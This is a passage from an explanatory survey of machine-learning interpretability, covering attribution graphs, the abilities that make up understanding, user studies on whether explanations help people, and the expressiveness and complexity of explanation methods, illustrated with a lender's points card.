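3. *Draw a graph of influences.* The nodes are the words of the input, the active internal features, the corrections (or "error nodes") and a possible next word. Each arrow shows how strongly one node directly affects another. To make these effects simple enough to add up, researchers freeze the model's attention patterns, which govern how it combines information from different words, at their values for this input. The graph therefore takes those patterns as given and does not explain them. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* keeps at most the 7,500 most influential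 internal features, because larger graphs do not fit well in memory.

4. *Label the features.* People look at the inputs that activate an internal feature most strongly, propose a meaning, and group features that seem to do the same job. In *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models*, which studies a model called Gemma-3-4b-it, human experts derive the final diagram from the graph. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a clustering method that reduces this work.

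5. *Test the labels by intervention.* Researchers switch a feature off, set it to its average value or turn it up, and check whether the output changes as the label predicts.

The last step matters because a plausible label is only a hypothesis. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) warned that unverified intuition can lead researchers to misread a network. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* reports that Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions when they studied whether language models plan rhyming words in advance. An internal feature must predict the word before the model writes it, and it must causally affect that word.

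An intervention can test the label given to a network's internal feature, but the result depends on which output the researcher measures. Suppose a small network has learned the lender's arithmetic, and someone labels one of its features "earlier default". Switching it off for the applicant who scored 0 should raise her score to 4 and turn the refusal into an approval. It should change nothing for people who never defaulted, and if their scores move too, the label is wrong or incomplete. Switching off another feature, labelled "three years at one address", lowers some scores by a point but never changes a decision, so a researcher who recorded only approvals and refusals would conclude that the feature does nothing.

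### How much the labels cover

On at least one task, it takes fewer internal features than neurons to explain a model's behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes experiments by Marks and colleagues on how a small language model, Pythia-70M, makes verbs agree with their subjects, such as by choosing "is" or "are". About 100 internal features, whose labels a person could read in an afternoon, explained more than half of the model's behaviour on the task. It took about 1,500 neurons to explain half.

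Those results still leave up to half of the behaviour unexplained, even though they cover only one piece of grammar in a model that is tiny by current standards. The labelled features were also not sufficient on their own. Removing error nodes severely disrupted the model, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* concludes that the interpretable part depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted.

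For influence graphs, researchers measure the remainder with two scores that run from 0 to 1. For the completeness score, they calculate the fraction of each node's incoming influence that comes from nodes other than error nodes, then average these fractions, giving more weight to nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is the fraction of influence, traced along whole paths from the input words to the output, that never passes through an error node. The two scores can differ widely in a long explanation because small gaps at each step add up. Suppose the influence runs through a chain of three steps, and at each step 80% comes from the previous labelled node and 20% from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, so nearly half of the influence on the output passes through error nodes, which have no label.

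Progress on these scores can be slow. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. Its own design, in which all layers share one budget of active features, scored highest. With 360 active features per token (a word or piece of a word), it beat a design with a separate budget for each layer by 0.04 on the replacement score and 0.008 on completeness. The replacement gain means that four more percentage points of the influence ran entirely through nodes that people can examine. Even these scores overstate how much anyone has understood, because they count every internal feature as explained, even those with no label or a wrong one, and leave out the frozen attention patterns.

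Mechanistic interpretability also complicates the account in *What is Interpretability?*. On a single input, the altered model matches the original exactly because the error nodes make up for whatever the transcoders miss. The result sounds like an equivalent explanation in a more familiar form, but nobody knows what the error nodes mean. An explanation can thus reproduce every output and still contain parts that are hard to interpret. It seems better to treat interpretability as a matter of degree, and to report how much of the behaviour the labels cover and which labels have passed a test.

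### Krishnan's objection

In *Against Interpretability* (2019), Krishnan argues that pursuing definitions of interpretability, explainability and understandability is misguided. According to *What is Interpretability?*, she thinks this pursuit reduces the problems caused by opacity to the single task of making networks more transparent, when there are other ways to solve them. The paper also cites her and Lipton as showing that scientists and engineers often leave "interpretability" undefined or presume that its meaning is obvious.

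Some problems can be solved without interpretability. A regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination can compare its decisions on matched applications without knowing what X2 means. Doshi-Velez and Kim, who want to make interpretability rigorous, concede that systems for sorting post or avoiding aircraft collisions do without it, either because mistakes have no significant consequences or because long study and use have shown that the system works. They also note that research on fairness and privacy flourished without interpretability once researchers had formal criteria for them. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* considers opacity in medicine a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to make sure that a model works beyond the cases it was trained on and to help clinicians and machines decide well together. One alternative to explanation that Grote examines is reliabilism, the view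 that a record of reliability can justify relying on a model.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher find Krishnan's point about other solutions compelling, but deny that it makes definitions useless. They argue that people who confuse interpretability with explainability will keep misunderstanding each other until someone separates the two. This is a fair reason to define the word, but it doesn't show that anyone needs the property.

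Doshi-Velez and Kim make a better argument for needing interpretability. They trace the demand for it to *incompleteness*, which means that people cannot fully state what they want from a system. Nobody can list every situation in which a self-driving car might fail. A clinical system may control cholesterol well, because its designers measured that, but ignore whether patients will keep taking the medicine. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish incompleteness from ordinary uncertainty, such as the margin of error that engineers can calculate for a missile's estimated position. Krishnan's objection is convincing when people can state a purpose precisely, because they can then test for it directly. Otherwise, they may not know which test to run, and examining the parts may reveal a fault that nobody thought to look for.

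Testing outputs may not be enough in science either. *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning*, a reply to another philosopher, Sullivan, argues that researchers who use a network to explain a phenomenon may be held back by what they do not understand about the network. It adds that this should worry anyone who wants to avoid predictions based on spurious correlations.

The mammogram network might rely on a mark that one hospital's scanner leaves on its images. Testing the network on images from other hospitals would probably expose this fault, if someone thought to do it. Finding an internal feature that responds to the mark could expose it without a second hospital, and switching that feature off would show how much it affected the network's output. Failing to find such a feature would prove much less, because the mark's influence might run through the error nodes.

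## Understandability and what a person comes to grasp

Understandability depends on both the system and the person trying to understand it, so a claim that a system is understandable should name the audience. A lender may print a correct key beside every code on its points card. A retired loan officer who is refused a loan will then see at once why, but someone who has never heard of credit scoring may read the same card and key and still not understand the refusal. The lender can shorten the card to make the system simpler, or go through it with the applicant to improve their understanding of it.

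A claim that a system is understandable also has to specify what counts as understanding it. A credit applicant may be satisfied to know that she was rejected because of an earlier default, but the scorecard's developer should know much more.

### Six abilities

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, describe understanding in terms of what a person who understands can do. They compared accounts of understanding from philosophy, psychology, AI and human factors research, found that similar abilities recurred, and sorted these into six clusters. Their example is a system that ranks job applicants, but the table below applies the clusters to the lender, whose applicant scored 3 − 4 + 1 = 0 and needed 2 points.

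| Ability | For the refused applicant | For the card's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising what a piece of information stands for | Reads "0" as her total and sees that it is below the 2 points she needed | Knows which field in the data feed records defaults |
| Assessing whether an output, or another aspect of the system, is adequate | Notices that the default on her file belongs to someone else | Notices that the card turns away many people who would have repaid |
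| Predicting what the system will do | Expects another refusal if she reapplies with the same file | Can give the decision for all eight kinds of applicant |
| Intervening to reach a goal | Has the wrong default removed, which takes her to 4 points | Changes a point value and gets the intended change in decisions |
| Explaining how a result came about | Tells an adviser that the default cost her four points and the loan | Shows how the lines and the threshold combine, and why the address never decides a case |
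| Designing a system that meets set requirements | Could draw up a workable card herself, which no appeal demands | Draws up a new card on which old defaults count for less |

The two people differ most in how they can intervene. The applicant can change only what goes into the card, and as long as the default stays on her file, her best possible score is 0, so more years at her address won't help. The developer can change the card itself. Cutting the penalty for a default from 4 points to 2 would raise her score to 2 and get her the loan. It would also make the address affect the outcome for the first time, because someone with a job and a default but a recent move would score 1 and still fail. A developer who did not foresee this would understand the card less well than he thought.

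Speith and colleagues arrange the abilities as a pyramid, with recognising at the bottom, designing at the top, and intervening and explaining side by side. The order is only a tendency, since someone can explain a model's arithmetic correctly and still lack the knowledge of lending to judge whether a refusal was reasonable. Not every explanation should aim for the top, because an applicant who wants to contest a decision mainly needs to assess it. Speith and colleagues also argue that training a deep neural network is not designing in their sense, because the people who train it do not specify how its parts work. The card's developer may therefore understand the card in a way that a network's developers do not understand the network.

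Krishnan, who doubts that definitions of interpretability are worth pursuing, argues that abilities are more plausibly a result of interpretability than part of what it is. The same objection applies to defining understanding by abilities. A person who cannot speak may understand a decision perfectly and be unable to explain it. People can also seem to have an ability without understanding anything, as when someone recites a letter from memory or guesses well. A person who always guesses "refused" will be right about six of the eight kinds of applicant on the lender's card.

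Speith and colleagues reply that a careful test can distinguish explaining from reciting and predicting from guessing, for example by asking people to reword an explanation or to predict a range of different cases. They concede that abilities may not capture all of understanding, but claim that abilities serve the purposes of XAI. That seems right for comparing two refusal letters, because a tester can check whether an applicant can find the error on her file much more easily than whether she has grasped the decision in some deeper sense.

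### From information to a satisfied aim

People usually want to understand a system so that they can appeal a decision, fix a fault or judge how far to rely on the system. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster et al., 2021) describes how explanations serve these aims. An explanation method provides information that helps a person understand some aspect of the system, and this understanding affects how far the person's aims are satisfied. Context influences both how the information affects understanding and how understanding affects satisfaction of the aims. If the aims remain unsatisfied, that is a reason to adjust the method or choose another.

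Stakeholders fall into five classes: users, developers, people affected by the system's decisions, organisations that deploy the system, and regulators. At the lender, the loan officer is the user and the applicant is an affected person.

Langer and colleagues distinguish two ways to satisfy an aim such as fairness. Satisfaction is *substantial* if the card is fair, and *epistemic* if the applicant is in a position to know whether it is fair. A clear letter contributes directly only to her knowledge, and the card becomes fairer only if somebody uses that knowledge to change it.

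The chain helps locate a failure. A letter that cites "X2 = 1" breaks the chain between information and understanding, because the applicant receives the information but cannot tell what it means. The chain breaks later for an applicant with a genuine default, who may understand her refusal completely and still have no way of getting the loan.

In 2021, there was little evidence that the chain described what explanations achieve in practice. Langer and colleagues collected more than 100 publications in which XAI was expected to satisfy some aim, but most did not test whether it did. For trust, they list 67 works that made the claim without investigating it, two with supporting evidence, three with mixed results and six with inconclusive ones.

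Explanations can also affect people without helping them understand the system. In an earlier experiment by Eiband and colleagues, people found a system that recommended healthy choices more trustworthy when it explained its recommendations, but an empty explanation had the same effect. Langer and colleagues could answer that the proper aim is trust that matches how good the system is, which an empty explanation cannot supply. But a company that measures only whether trust increased would not know whether it matched the system's quality.

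### Felt and tested understanding

The easiest way to find out whether people understand something is to ask them. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from tools such as LIME and SHAP in seven scenarios, once alone and once with an explanation written by a large language model. After each chart, participants rated the statement "I understand how the model works" on a scale from 1 to 5. The added text raised the average rating from 3.61 to 3.96, and trust in the model's prediction rose from 3.76 to 4.01.

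These ratings do not show whether anyone read a chart correctly. Some of the rise in trust may also be a response to promotional claims in the language model's text. The model was instructed to include accuracy improvements where available, and its text beside a heatmap of a circuit board reported that such heatmaps had helped inspectors catch 93% of defects instead of 82%.

Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, compared ratings with test results. They asked 189 Americans to choose the best age for people in invented cases to start drawing Social Security, the state pension. After each of ten practice cases, everyone saw the right answer. One group also received a useful explanation, for instance that someone likely to live a long time should claim later to get larger monthly payments. A second group received an empty explanation, for instance that claiming at 70 brings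 this person the most money. A third group got no explanation.

In a test without help, participants given useful explanations were off by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 for those given empty explanations and 2.87 for those given none. The difference between useful and empty explanations was statistically significant. The difference between useful explanations and none was not quite significant for error, but it was for the bonuses participants earned for accuracy. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent.

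Because satisfaction differs from a feeling of understanding, Shymanski and colleagues also asked whether the explanations had helped people understand the cases. They could not show that the groups' answers differed, or that they were equal. People who did better on the test tended to rate the explanations as more helpful. Ratings may therefore give some indication of how well a person is doing but be a poor guide to the quality of the explanation. The experiment tested whether people had learned some pension rules, which is only part of understanding the system that applies them.

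A test can also change how much people think they understand. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which people who had received explanations of single decisions rated their own understanding lower after being tested on it.

*Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 100 user studies, describes an established scheme that measures satisfaction with an explanation separately from the person's mental model of the system and their performance on a task. Tests of the mental model generally take one of three forms.

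Speith and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Piltaver and others in which people had to work out a decision tree's output.

*Spotting errors.* Some studies ask people to find a fault in a model or pick the better of several models. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), participants saw five pictures that three image classifiers had labelled identically. Only the explanations differed, and participants had to choose the classifier that would be most accurate on other pictures. The researchers had selected pictures for which the more accurate classifiers came with more reasonable explanations. Participants could therefore often succeed by choosing the explanation that looked most sensible, but this habit would mislead them when a bad model came with a plausible explanation.

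One test of understanding is whether a person can find a change that alters the outcome. The applicant passes if she names the default, but not if she names her address. Piltaver and colleagues used a version of this test with decision trees. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), 25 people had to estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction and reason about how the prediction would change if a feature changed. They answered 83.2% of five warm-up questions correctly, but this figure is only a rough indication because there were so few people and questions.

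### A price model, shown and hidden

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is an older study, but the largest of those testing whether people understand a model better when they can see inside it. It reports four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, on 3,800 people from an online labour market. Participants estimated what apartments on New York's Upper West Side had sold for, with help from a linear model, which works much like the points card.

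The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, which also included bedrooms, the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. They also varied whether people could see the model's weights. Participants in the "clear" groups saw the weight on every feature the model used, while those in the "black-box" groups saw only its final price. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. Rounded to the nearest $100,000, the two models' prices matched for all but one apartment, so for the rest the four groups received the same advice and differed only in what they could see of how the model produced it. A fifth group had no model.

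In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate. The researchers included the last two because the model would overprice them. It added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, and both apartments had only one bedroom. One had two bathrooms, and the other, which the researchers had invented, had three.

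People who could see the weights of the two-feature model predicted its prices best, as the researchers had expected. People who could see all eight weights did worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned this second comparison, but the result also appeared in their next experiment.

Seeing the model did not make people follow it more closely. The estimates of people with the clear two-feature model were just as far from its prices as those of people with the eight-feature black box. The two-feature group said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this had no visible effect on their estimates. On ordinary apartments, people would have done better, on average, to copy the model's price than to adjust it.

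For the apartment with three bathrooms, people in the clear groups stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people in the black-box groups did. Seeing how the model worked made them less likely to correct its mistake. For the apartment with two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model, though the clear groups' estimates were further from the real sale price.

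The other three experiments tested possible explanations of these results.

- *Unfamiliar prices.* The second experiment, with 750 new participants, divided the prices by ten to bring them into line with the rest of the country. The main results were the same.

- *How far people move.* Someone whose estimate matches the model's may have followed it or may have agreed all along. In the third experiment, 1,000 people therefore priced every apartment before they heard of the model, and revised their estimates afterwards. The researchers calculated the "weight of advice", which is the distance a person moved divided by the distance between the first estimate and the model's price. A person who starts at $600,000, sees a model price of $1 million and settles on $800,000 has a weight of 0.5. The clear two-feature model and the eight-feature black box had similar weights. This time, people in the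 clear groups were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes.

- *Too much information.* The fourth experiment gave 800 people the two-feature model, either clear or as a black box, and warned half of them when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the inflated prices. With it, the two groups no longer differed significantly.

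Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the details of a model can distract people from the details of the case. The fourth experiment fits this account but does not prove it, since nobody measured where participants were looking, and an explicit warning might help even if something other than distraction caused the oversight. The experiments covered only one kind of model and one task, with lay participants. People with the two-feature model could see that it did not use six of the facts on their screens, which may have lowered their opinion of it.

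### Visible models since 2025

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. Their model added up a separate contribution from each feature, such as temperature or time of day. Half of the participants saw curves showing how each contribution varied. Many participants then had to decide whether to use the model for the whole task. Of those who had seen the curves, 63.9% chose it, compared with 60.2% of those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Letting people adjust the model's predictions by up to 50 bikes raised the share who chose it much more, from 51.1% to 73.9%.

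This agrees with the earlier finding that visibility does not make people rely on a model more, but it does not repeat the finding of harm. People who saw the curves had a slightly lower average error, 108.8 bikes against 115.9, but the difference was not significant. Bohlen and colleagues estimate that they would have needed 1,289 participants to reliably detect an effect this small. They showed the curves before the task and did not check whether anyone had studied them, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much people understood.

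A pilot study by some of the same researchers, *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026), did test understanding. The researchers deliberately trained a bike-rental model on too little data, so that it made odd predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. All 42 participants saw the model's curves and knew that it was imperfect. They practised on 16 cases, and the researchers had chosen half of these because the model got them badly wrong.

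On new cases, the participants' average error was 99 bikes, compared with the model's 121. They correctly answered about 48% of the questions on how the model worked (20% expected from guessing) and found about 33% of its weak spots (17% expected from guessing). During practice, half of them could ask a chatbot questions and the other half had a fixed list of questions and answers, but there was no measurable difference between the two groups.

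These people saw a model's workings and still corrected its mistakes, unlike many of those who priced apartments. But they had been looking for mistakes from the start, much like the people who received a warning in the fourth apartment experiment. Every participant also saw the curves, so Kruschel and colleagues cannot tell how much people learned from them and how much they learned through practice or already knew about cycling in the wind. Even after sessions averaging 74 minutes, participants got about half of the questions about the model wrong.

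### Whether seeing more means understanding more

In these experiments, showing people two weights helped them predict a model, but showing them eight made their predictions worse than showing them none. The results therefore do not support a general rule that more transparency yields more understanding. They fit Lipton's notion of simulatability, since a longer calculation is harder to work through even when every number is visible.

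The effect also depends on which ability a study tests. People in the black-box groups wrongly expected the model to allow for the strange layout of the apartment with three bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that these people so guessed the model would predict a lower price than it did, and then kept their own estimates low too. If this is right, a mistaken idea of the model helped them estimate the price better. People with the clear two-feature model were good at predicting its output but poor at assessing it, which is a reason to test these abilities separately.

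The audience matters too. The researchers designed their trick case by examining the model's weights, where they could easily see that it gave too much weight to extra bathrooms. They had statistical training and a reason to look for faults. The same numbers seem to have distracted lay participants who were trying to price an apartment.

People can sometimes learn about a model without seeing inside it. In *INSIGHTS* (2026), 103 people studied selected examples of the behaviour of a model that makes predictions from time series. They correctly identified its behaviour in 77% or 68% of cases, depending on how the examples had been chosen, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Graduate students did better than the other participants.

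Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that designers flag unusual cases, ask people for their own estimate before showing them the model's, and hide the model's workings until someone asks for them. Their experiments give some support to the first two suggestions but did not test the third. A lender with a three-line card can probably just print it. If the card has 400 lines and the result for eight weights carries over, applicants who receive the whole card may be worse at predicting the lender's decisions than applicants who receive nothing, so the lender should test a summary on real applicants before relying on publication alone.

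## Expressiveness of models and of explanations

The expressiveness of a kind of model is the range of rules it can represent. A 400-line points card is harder to follow than a three-line one, but lenders usually accept this because a longer or more complicated model can make distinctions that a short one cannot. Languages for explaining models also differ in expressiveness, since a list of weights, a set of rules and an English sentence can state different things. A model may therefore follow a rule that the language of its explanations cannot state.

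### What a model can represent

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) describes a model's expressivity as the "volume" of the space of functions it can reach. It calls model A more expressive than model B if A can approximate at least every function that B can. Taken literally, this makes every model more expressive than itself, so "at least as expressive" would be more accurate. The comparison also makes most sense between kinds of model, because a finished model computes only one function. For example, a lender's card with 3, −4 and 1 printed on it computes a single function, and the range of functions comes from all the cards the lender could have printed.

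Suppose a bank looks at two features, whether an applicant has a mortgage and whether she has a car loan, and approves people who have exactly one. It rejects people with neither because they have no record of repayments, and people with both because they owe too much. No points card can express this rule. To see why, suppose a card gives *m* points for a mortgage and *c* points for a car loan, and the bank approves anyone with at least *t* points.

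- Someone with neither loan scores 0, and the card must refuse her, so *t* is greater than 0.
- Someone with only a mortgage must pass, so *m* is at least *t*.
- Someone with only a car loan must pass, so *c* is at least *t*.
- Someone with both loans scores *m* + *c*, which is at least 2*t*. Since *t* is positive, 2*t* is more than *t*, and the card approves a person whom the bank wants to refuse.

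Giving everybody some points to start with would not help, because that has the same effect as lowering the threshold.

A small decision tree can represent the rule "approve applicants who have exactly one of the two loans". It checks whether the applicant has a mortgage, then, whatever the answer, whether she has a car loan, and approves her if the two answers differ. Two yes-or-no features allow 16 possible rules, including "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". Trees can represent all 16, while points cards can represent all except "exactly one" and its reverse, "both or neither".

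A neural network can also follow the bank's rule with just two internal units. One counts the applicant's loans, and the other counts any loans beyond the first. Subtracting twice the second number from the first gives 1 for applicants with exactly one loan and 0 for everyone else.

The bank could fix its card by adding a third line, "has both loans", worth −2 points. With one point for each loan and a threshold of 1, the card then gives the correct result in every case. The new line is an engineered input of the kind Lipton describes, so a card's expressiveness depends on which features its designer allows.

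The definition does not account for size, though. A rule that approves anyone with at least 6 out of 11 favourable features fits on a card with 11 lines, worth one point each. A tree can represent the same rule, but it needs at least 462 end points that approve, one for each way of choosing 6 features from 11. With unlimited size, trees and neural networks can both represent every possible rule on yes-or-no features, so they are equally expressive on such features, even if one has to be much larger than the other.

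### What an explanation can state

The idea that explanations have expressive power goes back at least to a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle of methods for extracting rules from trained neural networks. Holena (2005), in *Extraction of Fuzzy Logic Rules from Data*, sets out the criteria by which they classified these methods:

- the expressive power of the rules, meaning what the rules are able to convey;
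- translucency, or how far the rules reflect the way the network's individual units produce its output;
- how widely the method applies to networks in common use;
- the quality of the rules, which includes their accuracy, comprehensibility and fidelity to the network;
- the amount of computation the method needs.

Holena considers expressive power the key criterion, and thinks it depends mainly on the truth values a rule can have. A Boolean rule is either true or false, while a fuzzy rule can be true to a degree, so "has a stable job" might be 0.7 true of someone eight months into a contract. Duch's lecture notes, *Understanding the data*, describe expressive power more simply as the types of rules a method extracts.

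Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec (2018) applied the notion to explanations of prediction models in general. As *Properties of Explanations* summarises them, expressive power is the "language" or structure of the explanations a method can generate. It is a property of the method, whereas fidelity and comprehensibility are properties of individual explanations. The distinction is useful because a method whose language can state the bank's rule may still produce an explanation that gets the rule wrong or words it badly.

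*Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) finds the 1995 scheme too complex because its criteria overlap, citing the strong dependency between the expressive power and the quality of extracted rules. The rule about 6 out of 11 features illustrates this dependency. Stating it takes 462 rules in a language that has only if-then rules with conditions joined by "and". Some extraction methods also allow "M-of-N" rules, which apply when at least M out of N conditions are true and can state it in one line. Duch observes that M-of-N rules are sometimes more compact and comprehensible. A more expressive explanation language can therefore make a system easier to understand, although more expressive models are reputed to be harder to understand. But expressive power and quality are still separate criteria, because an explanation can be long and confusing even when its language allows a short, clear one.

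Richer languages are also harder to use. All the methods Holena reviewed for extracting fuzzy rules needed a specially built network. He sketched an algorithm for ordinary networks, but its computations are doubly exponential. For example, a quantity that grows as 2 to the power of 2^*n* exceeds four billion when *n* is 5. Holena therefore offers the algorithm as proof that extraction is possible in principle.

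Confalonieri and Guizzardi, in *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI*, describe a similar problem with ontologies, which are formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. More expressive logics capture richer meaning, but often no reasoning procedure for them is both sound (drawing only correct conclusions) and complete (finding all of them). Where such a procedure exists, it can be too slow to be practical. The lightweight logic EL allows little more than "and" and "there is some". Computers can reason in it efficiently, and biomedical ontologies use it widely. But it has no "not", so it could not describe the bank's successful applicant who has a mortgage and no car loan.

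### Shapley values and the "exactly one" rule

Many post-hoc tools, including SHAP, produce explanations as a list of numbers, one for each feature. SHAP bases its numbers on Shapley values, which are used in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for the case being explained and its average output.

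The calculation starts with the average output for all applicants. It then reveals the applicant's features one at a time, each time averaging the output over applicants who share all the features revealed so far. The feature just revealed gets credit for the change in the average. Because the credits depend on the order in which the features are revealed, the calculation is repeated for every possible order and each feature's credits are averaged.

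Let 1 stand for the bank's approval and 0 for refusal, and suppose that the four kinds of applicant are equally common. The average output is then 0.5. For an applicant with a mortgage and no car loan, revealing the mortgage first leaves the average at 0.5, because the bank approves half of all applicants with mortgages, so the mortgage is credited with 0. Then revealing that she has no car loan raises the output to 1, so the absence of a car loan is credited with 0.5. In the reverse order, the absence of a car loan is credited with 0 and the mortgage with 0.5. Averaging over both orders gives each feature 0.25.

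| Applicant | Decision | Credit for mortgage status | Credit for car loan status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage only | Approved | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Car loan only | Approved | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Both | Refused | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Neither | Refused | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The numbers add up correctly, with 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1 for an approval and 0.5 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for a refusal. But none of the lists includes the rule, and an applicant cannot work it out from her own list alone.

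A second bank could send the same list. Its model starts everyone at 0.5, adds 0.25 for a mortgage or subtracts 0.25 for having none, and does the reverse for a car loan. An applicant with only a mortgage scores 1, and each of her features gets +0.25, exactly as at the first bank. If she paid off the mortgage and took out a car loan, the first bank would still approve her, while the second would give her the lowest possible score, 0. Both banks' lists are correct, so better calculation would not remove the ambiguity, which arises because the language has no entry for how two features work together.

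Summaries over many applicants can be even less informative. Having a mortgage has a credit of +0.25 in one kind of case and −0.25 in another, so its average credit is 0, which wrongly suggests that it doesn't matter. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes software that avoids this by collecting the evidence for and against a decision separately. Its users could see that a mortgage sometimes helps and sometimes hurts, but not that the effect depends on the car loan.

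Robnik-Šikonja also shows why it matters how a method calculates the numbers. In his example, the outcome depends on whether an odd number of three features are present, and a fourth feature is irrelevant. The bank's rule has the same form with two features. A simple method, EXPLAIN, hides one feature at a time. Hiding any relevant feature lowers the model's probability for the correct answer from 1 to 0.5, so each gets a credit of 0.5, and the irrelevant feature gets 0. These credits correctly identify the relevant features, but they add up to 1.5, while the prediction is only 0.5 above average.

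Redundant features are a worse problem for EXPLAIN. If the bank approved everyone with at least one loan, hiding either loan of a person with two would not change the decision, so both loans would get a contribution of 0. A second method, IME, uses all subsets of the features, and its contributions correspond to Shapley values. It gives each relevant feature one sixth in the three-feature example, and each loan 0.125 for the person with two loans. With 20 features there are more than a million subsets, so in practice the program approximates these values from a sample.

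*Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* (2019) describes an alternative called Break Down, which keeps the credits from a particular order of the features. It points out that the order matters for models that do not simply add up their features. The bank's applicant with a mortgage would see credits of 0 and 0.5 in one order, and 0.5 and 0 in the other. Seeing both orders would alert her that the features interact, which the Shapley average hides. But she would still have to work out how they interact, which the bank could tell her in one sentence: "We approve people who have exactly one of these loans."

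### The claimed trade-off with interpretability

Gambhir and colleagues see lower expressiveness as a fundamental drawback of models whose structure people can easily understand. Their chart of common models starts with simple formulas that have few adjustable numbers, such as Newton's law of gravity. These are easy to interpret but can take only a narrow range of forms. Ensembles of decision trees come next, then neural networks, which are highly expressive and barely interpretable. They add that the ranking is subjective. In science, they suggest, the best choice is often the most interpretable model that is just expressive enough for the features of interest.

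Part of this trade-off follows from the definitions. Gambhir and colleagues compare interpretability to description length, roughly how much it takes to write a model down, and say that an unknown or highly complex model is uninterpretable by definition. A counting argument gives their claim some independent support. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 kinds of applicant, and so 2^1,024 possible rules. There are far too few short descriptions for that many rules, so most of them need a description about as long as a list of all 1,024 decisions. If a kind of model can represent all of these rules, most of the rules it can represent are too long for anyone to keep in mind.

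The counting argument applies to most of the rules that an expressive kind of model can represent. But lenders do not pick rules at random, so a particular trained model may be an exception. The network with two internal units, for example, belongs to a very expressive kind of model, yet anyone can say what each of its units counts.

The position of proprietary models on the chart has little to do with expressiveness. Gambhir and colleagues put them at the uninterpretable extreme because their users have no access to them. A secret three-line card would belong there too, because its lack of transparency would make it hard to interpret, even though it is one of the least expressive models anyone could use.

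### Which questions a computer can answer quickly

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) tested the folklore about readable models by analysing how much computation it takes to answer questions about a single decision, rather than relying on people's impressions of readability. If a question is provably easier to answer for decision trees than for neural networks, under standard assumptions, they consider trees more interpretable with respect to that question. The models they study take only yes-or-no features as inputs.

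The lender's original card can illustrate the questions, with the applicant it refused because of an earlier default.

*Minimum change* is the smallest number of features that would have to be different for the decision to change. For her that number is one, because changing the default alone would be enough.

A *smallest sufficient reason* is the smallest set of her features that guarantees the decision, whatever values her other features take. Her default alone guarantees refusal, because nobody with a default can score above 0. A related question is whether a given set of features is sufficient.

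*Counting* means finding how many ways of filling in the unknown features lead to approval. If the lender knows only that an applicant has a stable job, two of the four ways to fill in the rest lead to approval.

| Question | Decision trees | Points cards | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Quick | Quick | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Quick | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
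| Checking a proposed reason | Quick | Quick | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting | Quick | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Quick" means the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. For the hard questions, nobody knows a method that is quick in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The label for the smallest sufficient reason in a neural network means the question would probably stay hard even if a computer could answer every NP-complete question instantly.

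Cards make the first question easy because each line acts independently. A program can rank the features by how much changing each one would help and change the most helpful ones first, without trying combinations. The path that an applicant follows through a tree always gives a sufficient reason for the decision, but not necessarily the shortest one. Suppose a tree first tests whether applicants have a mortgage, then tests all of them for defaults and refuses anyone who has one. The path for an applicant with a default includes both features, although the default alone is enough for a refusal. In a large tree, finding the shortest reason may require searching very many combinations.

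*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2025) studies decision trees, rule sets, rule lists, and ensembles of these. It finds that some types of explanation can be impractical to compute even for models considered interpretable, while others can be computed efficiently under the right conditions.

These results give mixed support for the trade-off. Neural networks do worse than trees on every question and worse than cards on every question except counting, which fits the folklore. But trees, which are more expressive than cards, are harder to explain on one question and easier on another. Barceló and colleagues conclude that the comparison depends on the question asked.

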